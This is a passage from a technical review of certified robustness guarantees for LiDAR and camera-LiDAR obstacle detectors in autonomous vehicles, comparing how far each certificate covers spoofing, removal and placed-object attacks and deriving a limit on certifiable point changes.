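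*COMMIT* certifies detectors, including one that uses only LiDAR, against changes in the position of the car in front. The car may turn by up to 30° or appear at a different distance between 10 and 15 m. *COMMIT* certifies that the detector still reports the car with enough confidence, or that the predicted box still overlaps the true one enough. The certificate doesn't cover laser spoofing or objects an attacker places in the scene, and it doesn't rule out an extra box elsewhere in the scan.

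### Guarantees for obstacles without labels

Another line of research proves that a vehicle will detect an obstacle, whatever it is. Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) argue in *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* that to avoid hitting an obstacle, a vehicle needs to know how far away it is and which part of the road it blocks, but not its class. Emergency braking can still work if an attack changes a car's label to "van", but not if the detector draws no box around the car. The label that point-count certificates protect therefore matters less for avoiding a collision than the box does.

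Labels still matter if the software uses them to decide what to ignore. Bansal and colleagues list four fatal collisions involving automated vehicles. In three, the system didn't detect the obstacle. In the fourth, the system kept changing its classification of a pedestrian and ignored her. A guaranteed stable label might have helped there, although no attacker was involved.

The method analyses an algorithm that separates obstacles from the ground by geometry, without a neural network. It produces a rule of roughly the form y ≥ ax + b, where y is the obstacle's height, x is its distance, and a and b depend on the LiDAR. If the stated conditions hold, the algorithm is certain to detect any obstacle that satisfies the rule. Given a minimum obstacle height, engineers can calculate the distance at which detection is certain, and then the highest speed from which the vehicle can stop in time.

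The conditions exclude most of the attacks described so far. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023), which applies the same approach to air taxis, requires that within a known range, a ray produces no return only if it met no solid surface. Laser removal, mirrors and absorbent materials all break that condition.

The guarantee also doesn't cover false obstacles. *Perception Simplex* (2022), which calculated the minimum detectable height for Waymo's beam angles, acknowledges that its model leaves out the features that reduce false alarms and those that draw boundaries around obstacles. An injected wall would count as an obstacle, and the vehicle would stop, as Sato and colleagues' Autoware vehicle did.

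### When a perception error becomes a driving error

An error in one scan may do no harm if the next scan corrects it. Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025), in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, studied how long an error must last to cause trouble. They inserted errors directly into a simulated detector's output and observed two simple controllers, one for emergency braking and one for keeping a safe distance. The emergency controller brakes when the time to collision, which is the distance divided by the closing speed, falls below 1.2 seconds.

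On a simulated highway, the car in front disappeared from the detector's output for more than 0.4 seconds, or about four scans at ten scans a second. Collisions followed in 27.3% of runs, compared with none when the error was absent. When the car reappeared, the controller treated it as a new object and braked 0.6 seconds late on average. At a closing speed of 60 km/h, the gap between the cars shrinks by 10 m during that delay.

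False obstacles caused emergency braking in 41.8% of highway runs, and in most of those cases the obstacle lasted less than 0.3 seconds. The vehicle never hit anything as a result, but braking hard for no reason can cause a rear-end collision. Detections that flickered on and off made the vehicle alternate between braking and accelerating in 52.4% of runs.

A few uncertified scans may therefore be harmless. If the detector always supplied the right box, a certified label in at least one of every four scans would keep the car from disappearing for more than 0.4 seconds. But the detection might still flicker in the other scans, which could make the self-driving vehicle brake erratically.

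Ganiuly and colleagues also tested changes to the controllers. Requiring an obstacle to appear in three consecutive scans before emergency braking reduced false braking by 63.7%. Slowing down when detections became unstable cut the highway collision rate from 27.3% to 9.4% but made trips 6.8% longer.

The exact percentages may not carry over to real vehicles, because the controllers were deliberately simple and the researchers chose the errors instead of simulating an attack on the points. They also report emergency braking in 6.1% of the normal runs, which is hard to reconcile with a time to collision that never fell below 1.6 seconds in those runs, above the 1.2-second threshold for braking. The controller's own estimates may have differed from the true values.

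These safeguards handle short errors most easily, and a persistent attack can outlast them. The attacks in *ATLAS* last for 32 scans, more than ten times the three-scan requirement. A false car passes the test if the detector reports it in three consecutive scans, and a hidden car can stay missing for far longer than 0.4 seconds.

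## Could a certificate be built that covers attacks of this size?

No certificate can cover the largest injection and removal attacks if the system uses only one LiDAR scan and must detect real cars. A real car changes some number of the returns from an empty road, so a guarantee that covered that many changes to the empty-road scan would force the detector to miss the car. Better certificates could cover far more changed points than PointCert and PointGuard do, especially if the changes lie close together. Covering the loss of a whole object requires information from another time, sensor or vehicle.

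### Why an empty road can't have a large certificate

This limit follows from the definition of certified perturbation size that Liu and colleagues and Zhang, Jia and colleagues share. Let E be the scan of an empty road, and C the scan of the same road with a car on it. If the car intercepts N rays and all of them return, the perturbation size d(E,C) is N. Suppose a detector reports no car in E, with a certificate that this result holds for up to t(E) changes. If t(E) is N or more, the certificate covers C, so the detector must report no car there either. A detector that reports the car in C must therefore have t(E) < N.

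The scan with the car needs a certificate too, and the two compete. Consider a scan H that contains h of the car's N returns, with the road still visible on the other rays. H is h changes away from E and N − h changes away from C. If t(E) ≥ h and t(C) ≥ N − h, the detector would have to report both a car and no car in H. Some value of h produces this contradiction whenever the two certified sizes add up to N or more, so

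t(E) + t(C) < N

The car at 40 m changes about 130 returns. A detector could guarantee its answer against 64 changes with the car present and 64 on the empty road. It could instead cover 100 changes on the empty road, but then only 29 with the car present. The next table compares an equal split with the earlier limits for modifications, which assume a unanimous vote.

| Distance | Returns the car changes | Limit with an equal split | PointCert | PointGuard |
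|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | about 2,060 | about 1,030 | 20 | about 90 |
| 20 m | about 510 | about 250 | 5 | about 20 |
| 40 m | about 130 | 64 | 1 | 5 |
| 75 m | about 37 | 18 | 0 | 1 |

Existing certificates are far below the limit, so they could be improved. PointCert's ceiling, for example, comes from its number of groups. But any attack that changes more than half of the rays a car would intercept exceeds an equal split at every distance, and the strongest injection attacks changed 80% to 98.5% of the points they could reach.

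An unequal split doesn't help much. Adaptive removal erased 96% of the points on one sensor, or about 1,980 of the car's 2,060 points at 10 m. A certificate for any 1,980 changes to the car's scan would force the detector to report a car whenever 80 of its points were present. An attacker could create a false car by injecting those 80 points, and at 40 m five would be enough. This trade-off between resisting removal and rejecting false cars is unavoidable for certificates. In the simulated attacks on nine detectors, the ones that resisted removal better also tended to accept more false cars.

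### How few points a real car can have

The sparsest obstacle that a vehicle has to detect limits how many points a certificate can cover on an empty road. Kobayashi and colleagues, who developed Shadow Hack, counted the points inside the box of every labelled car in KITTI. Of 28,242 cars, 2,820 had ten points or fewer, including 332 with none.

If a detector has to find a car that changes only ten returns, its certificate for the empty road can cover at most nine changes. If the certificates for the empty road and for the road with the car must be equally large, each can cover at most four. An empty-road certificate for ten changes would make the detector miss about 10% of KITTI's labelled cars, assuming that each car changes about as many returns as it has points in its box. For the 332 cars with no points in their boxes, the scan may look the same with or without the car. A detector can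 only guess that such a car is there, and Shadow Hack exploits detectors that have learned to make these guesses.

A vehicle doesn't need to react to all of these cars at once. Many may be far away or mostly hidden, although Kobayashi and colleagues don't break the count down by distance. A certificate could cover more changes close to the vehicle, where real obstacles return more points. On the Waymo grid, a pedestrian returns about 650 points at 10 m and 160 at 20 m. With an equal split, the limits for the empty road would be about 320 points at 10 m and 79 at 20 m.

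A certificate could therefore cover the early injection attacks, which placed 60 to 200 false points within 8 m of the vehicle. A fully visible pedestrian at 8 m returns about 1,000 points, so the limit there is about 500. But the detector would have to ignore any group of up to 200 points at that distance, even if they came from the visible part of a child stepping out from behind a parked car. Whether that is acceptable is a safety decision outside the scope of the proof.

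### When every point is gone

Even a certificate that covers only deletions faces a similar limit against removal attacks. A car and a pedestrian become the same empty cloud when all their points are removed, so at most one label can stay the same.

PointCert would label an empty cloud arbitrarily. The cloud has no groups to vote, so every label gets zero votes and the tie rule picks whichever label comes first in a fixed order, even if that label is "car".

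Suppose an attack leaves only five points of the car at 40 m, and a pedestrian or a hedge could have produced the same five. The classifier then can't give the correct answer in every case. A deletion certificate can therefore cover only deletions after which the remaining points still distinguish the object from everything else that could be there.

A system could avoid the wrong answer by calling an area free only if rays pass through it and return from something behind it. If no rays return, it would report the area as unknown. Deleting any number of returns could then make free space unknown, but couldn't make a solid obstacle count as free. The rule would fail against attacks that create false points behind the object, as high-frequency removal and upright mirrors can. It would also mark many areas as unknown in normal traffic, because dark surfaces and wet roads often return nothing.

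### What the limit leaves open

The limit applies to a system that reads one LiDAR scan. For a system that reads more, N is the number of changes across everything it reads. A detector that uses four scans may require an attacker to change the car's returns in all four. At ten scans a second, four scans take only 0.4 seconds, so using earlier scans delays a persistent attack more than it prevents it. The system also can't use earlier scans to reject every car that appears suddenly, because a real car can emerge from behind a lorry.

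A second sensor that the attacker can't control helps more. But if a guarantee covers every possible change to the LiDAR data, the LiDAR can't affect the answer, so the other sensor must be able to give the right answer alone.

Two sensors aren't enough if the attacker can fully control either one. Suppose the camera shows a car and the LiDAR doesn't. The attacker may have erased a real car from the LiDAR data or added a false one to the camera image, and the system receives the same data in both cases. With three sensors, a majority vote gives the right answer if the two that the attacker doesn't control are correct. The three could be a camera, a LiDAR and a radar, but darkness or fog could cause an error in one while an attack affects another.

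A threat model could also exclude point clouds that no attack can produce. If timing randomization prevents an attacker from reproducing the smooth surface of a car, the attacker can't turn E into C, and the limit doesn't apply. The proof would then have to cover the sensor as well as the classifier. This approach wouldn't help much on the VLP-16, where an attacker can choose the pattern of false points, which differ from a real surface by only about 10 cm.

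### Moving every point slightly

Some certificates allow an attacker to change every point, as long as the points don't move far. Randomized smoothing is the best-known example. Liu and colleagues point out that randomized smoothing requires a fixed number of points, so it can't cover additions or deletions.

Zhou and colleagues use a different method, called FreqCert. It connects each point to its nearest neighbours and breaks the resulting network down into frequencies, much as one can break a sound down into tones. Low frequencies describe the object's overall shape and high ones its fine detail. FreqCert sorts the points into overlapping frequency bands, classifies a sample from each band, and takes a vote. A small movement rarely changes a point's band, so it rarely changes a vote. No vote changes if the total movement is less than

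R = g Δλ / (4√K)

Here K = 128 is the number of frequencies that FreqCert keeps, Δλ is a gap between neighbouring frequencies, and g measures how close the least secure point is to switching bands. A single insecure point can therefore lower the guarantee for the whole cloud. A second bound allows more movement because it requires only a majority of the votes to stay the same.

Total movement is the square root of the sum of the squared distances that the points move. A certificate that limits total movement, like one that limits displacement in other ways, covers many tiny shifts but not laser spoofing, which moves many points by metres.

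Displacement certificates are a better fit for one of the placed objects, the couch on a car's roof that hid more cars after its surface was changed by a few centimetres. If the scan with the ordinary couch counts as the original, the attack moves many points a short distance. But the certificate would only guarantee that the detector gives the same answer as it does with the ordinary couch, which already hid the car in almost a quarter of cases.

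Zhou and colleagues argue that randomized smoothing is unreliable for point clouds, because moving points slightly can change which ones are neighbours or which ones the software filters out. This objection seems too strong, since randomized smoothing doesn't depend on the classifier's inner workings. If the classifier includes the filter, the guarantee covers the filter's effects.

### Clusters of added points

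A certificate can tolerate many more false points if it limits where they can be. In *Provable Defense Against Clustering Attacks on 3D Point Clouds*, Denipitiyage, Ajanthan and colleagues divide space into small cubes called voxels. Their method picks k occupied voxels at random and classifies all the points inside them, then repeats this many times and takes a vote. It resembles PointGuard but samples voxels instead of points, and the two methods become the same as the voxels shrink towards zero size.

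If a cloud occupies V voxels and the attack affects a of them, the number of possible samples that include an affected voxel is

Δ = C(V, k) − C(V − a, k)

The label stays the same if it leads every other label by at least 2Δ votes. The formula doesn't include the number of points in each affected voxel, so a thousand false points in one voxel count the same as a single false point.

For example, the rear of a car fills about 30 voxels if each is 30 cm wide. With k = 4 and a unanimous vote, the certificate covers four affected voxels, because about 55% of the samples still avoid them. A fifth affected voxel would reduce that share to 46%, below the required half. The four voxels could contain 13% of the car's rear, or about 270 of its 2,060 points at 10 m. PointGuard could cover about 90 modified points at that distance, but those points could be anywhere.

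The formula counts only voxels the cloud already occupies. A cluster in empty space, as with two drones beside a car, adds new voxels and new samples, so a guarantee for the clean cloud would need an extra term for them.

Denipitiyage and colleagues tested the method by adding one to three clusters of up to 200 points each to objects of 1,024 points. They also tested it by adding small false objects of up to 500 points. For computer-designed objects, their method and PointGuard were about equally accurate when the false object had fewer than 75 points. With more points, their method stayed accurate while PointGuard became less accurate. On scans of real indoor objects, the two methods performed about equally against the largest clusters, perhaps because those clusters spread across too many voxels.

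These results are accuracies under known attacks, not certified accuracies. The theorem requires a vote over all combinations of voxels, but the tests sampled only 10,000 of them.

A cluster certificate could work against attacks that use small placed objects, which put many points in a small volume. It suits laser attacks less well, because a chosen-pattern injection can fill every voxel of a false car and high-frequency removal can affect every voxel of a real one.

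### Patches of the LiDAR image

A LiDAR scan can be stored as an image, so a certificate could also use the threat model for patch attacks on ordinary images, in which an attacker can change every pixel in one connected area. Denipitiyage and colleagues based their method on a certificate of this kind that Levine and Feizi published in 2020.

A similar approach could protect the car at 20 m, which fills about 38 columns. The system could classify every strip of four neighbouring columns and take a vote over the 35 resulting labels. A patch w columns wide touches at most w + 3 strips. If the vote is unanimous and the correct label wins ties, the result holds even if 17 labels change, so the certificate covers a patch 14 columns wide. A patch of that width spanning every row contains about 190 of the car's 510 points. At this distance, PointCert covers 5 modifications and PointGuard about 20.

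The 30 cm road sign from the earlier example blocks about 13 columns when it stands 10 m from the sensor. This certificate would cover it, whether the sign's points replace the car's or the sign just leaves a gap. At 5 m, the sign blocks about 25 columns and would be too wide.

The weak point is the classifier, which would have to recognise a car from a strip 19 cm wide. The arithmetic shows how much a certificate gains by assuming that the changes are connected, but doesn't show that such a classifier would work. Making the strips also requires a correct outline of the car, which an attacked detector may not provide.

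### Whole sectors

A laser attack affects a range of azimuths, so a natural threat model allows the attacker to change every return in one sector and none outside it. Suppose a detector decides whether an object is present using only rays within 5° of it. An attack on a 20° sector could then affect decisions across 30°, and decisions in the other 330° would stay the same however many points the attacker changed. With an 85° sector, about as wide as the strongest attacks on the VLP-16, 265° would remain protected.

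| Situation | What one scan can guarantee |
|---|---|
| A real object at least 5° outside the sector | its box and label |
| A false object at least 5° outside the sector | that the attack can't create it |
| A real object partly inside the sector | possibly its label, if enough of its returns stay unchanged |
| A real object wholly inside the sector | nothing about its presence, type or distance |
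| A false object wholly inside the sector | nothing, because the attacker controls every return |

The fourth row follows from the argument about empty clouds, because an erased sector looks the same whatever it contained.

An attacker will usually target the object that matters most, such as the pedestrian ahead, so this guarantee alone wouldn't prevent the collision. It could help the vehicle find a safe place to stop, because most of its view would remain reliable. But the vehicle would need to know which sector the attacker controls, and a gap check can identify that sector only if it is empty.

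Many current detectors don't meet the condition in the example, because their networks combine information from distant parts of the scan. An engineer could make a detector meet the condition by running it separately on overlapping slices of the scan. The radio attack on the VLP-16 would still fall outside this threat model, since its false points formed a ring around the sensor.

### Certificates for cameras and LiDAR together

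*MMCert*, by Wang and colleagues, and *COMMIT* both cover systems that combine a camera with LiDAR. *Safety in Embodied AI*, a 2026 survey, describes *MMCert* as the first certified defence for models that combine several kinds of input.

In *MMCert*, changed camera pixels and changed depth pixels count toward the same limit. In the road-marking test, each random subset kept 9,000 camera pixels but only 1,000 depth pixels, so a changed camera pixel was nine times as likely to appear in a subset as a changed depth pixel. The earlier limit of about 320 changed depth pixels therefore falls to about 36 pixels if the attacker changes only camera pixels, or about 32 of each if the attacker changes equal numbers of both.

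Wang and colleagues recommend keeping fewer pixels from the sensor whose pixels an attacker can change more easily. If that sensor is the LiDAR, keeping fewer depth pixels raises the number of depth changes the certificate covers but makes the system rely more on the camera. The formula can cover corruption of the whole depth image only if the system keeps no depth pixels.

The paper's main text gives exact certified results only for another task, recognising emotions from video and sound. *MMCert* guaranteed the correct answer for more than 40% of the test clips when an attacker could modify eight video frames and eight audio frames, but for none when the attacker could modify ten of each. The guarantee covered more than 40% of the clips when the attacker could instead add ten of each, and more than 60% when the attacker could delete ten of each.

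*COMMIT* covers changes to the data from both sensors. Turning the car in front by 30° moves nearly all of its points, so the certificate covers far more changed points than PointCert's does. The proof is possible because a single number, the angle, determines all of these changes. *COMMIT* divides the range of angles into steps of 0.1° and tests 1,000 noisy copies of the data at each step, or 600,000 per scene.

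The next table gives the share of 62 simulated scenes that have a guarantee. "Reported" means the detector reports the car with a confidence of at least 0.8, and "overlap" means the detector's box overlaps the true box by at least 0.5.

| Detector | Sensors | Turned up to 30°: reported | Turned up to 30°: overlap | 10–15 m away: reported | 10–15 m away: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | camera | 76% | 0% | 27% | 0% |
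| SECOND | LiDAR | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CLOCs | both | 50% | 53% | 61% | 48% |
| FocalsConv | both | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The researchers conclude that combining sensors makes detectors more robust, but their results are mixed. CLOCs was the only detector with a guarantee in every column, while FocalsConv had none when the distance varied over the full range. For turns of up to 20°, the LiDAR-only detector had a certified overlap in all scenes, and CLOCs had one in 69%. The proof assumes that the distortion within each small step never exceeds the distortion at its ends. The researchers checked this assumption by experiment.

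Neither certificate covers an attacker who controls every LiDAR return in a sector. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, a 2026 paper that cites *MMCert*, is about certificates for mixed kinds of perturbation. However, no published certificate for camera and LiDAR detectors appears to cover a fully corrupted LiDAR.

Adding a sensor without a guarantee may help less than expected. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (October 2026) tested five camera-radar systems, using eight ways of altering the camera image and three ways of altering the radar points. Even moderate changes to the camera image caused severe errors because the systems relied mainly on the camera. The study recommends checking whether the sensors agree and switching away from one that becomes unreliable. *Safety in Embodied AI* cites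 evidence that training a system to resist attacks on one sensor can make it less robust to attacks on another.

### Can an attacker reach only one LiDAR?

Other vehicles can provide the missing information if their sensors still work. *Cooperative Perception for Safe Control of Autonomous Vehicles under LiDAR Spoofing Attacks* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) proposes that nearby vehicles share their scans. Each vehicle marks the ground where it sees an obstacle and any ground the obstacle hides. The system treats a place as unsafe only if both vehicles mark it.

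If an attacker injects a false car into one vehicle's scan, the system removes it because the other vehicle sees empty road there. The researchers prove that, under their models of injection, removal and placed objects, a real obstacle stays in the unsafe area if both vehicles can scan its location. The proof doesn't limit the number of changed points, so it could cover attacks far too large for any point-count certificate.

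In a CARLA simulation with two vehicles 20 m apart, the method correctly identified a normal scene, a false obstacle, and two removal attacks on a pedestrian. These four cases show how the method works but don't give an error rate, and none includes an object placed to fool the detector.

The proof for removal depends on the false points remaining in the scan. The attacked vehicle treats the area behind those points as hidden, so the pedestrian stays inside its marked area. But in the Physical Removal Attack on real sensors, the system discards the false points because they are too close. If the vehicle then marks nothing in that direction, the pedestrian is no longer in both vehicles' marked areas, even though the other vehicle still detects the pedestrian clearly. Using unfiltered data would help with some sensors, but the VLP-16 discards very near echoes internally. Treating every direction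 without returns as hidden would restore the protection but cause more false alarms.

The researchers also assume that a laser can attack only one LiDAR at a time, because the spoofing equipment covers a narrow angle and fooling several vehicles consistently would take careful coordination. This argument is reasonable for a false car, which has to appear in the same place from two viewpoints. It is weaker for removal, because two lasers could each erase a sector without a coordinated pattern, and high-frequency removal doesn't require predicting when the LiDARs will fire. Several LiDARs on one vehicle may offer less protection than LiDARs on separate vehicles, since a single beam might reach more than one of them.

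Placed objects don't fit the assumption, as the paper acknowledges, because every passing LiDAR can scan the same object. The method can still mark the object as an obstacle if it returns points, whatever the detector outputs. A flat mirror on the road is harder to handle because it can remove points from both vehicles' scans. Some objects can also mislead different kinds of sensor, and *COMMIT* cites physical attacks that fool cameras and LiDAR together.

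Vehicles that share scans must also estimate their positions accurately to line the scans up, but Zhang, Li and colleagues leave attacks on positioning out of their threat model. In simulation, laser spoofing has made a vehicle's estimated position drift. A vehicle with a wrong position estimate could classify a real pedestrian as fake even when both scans are correct.
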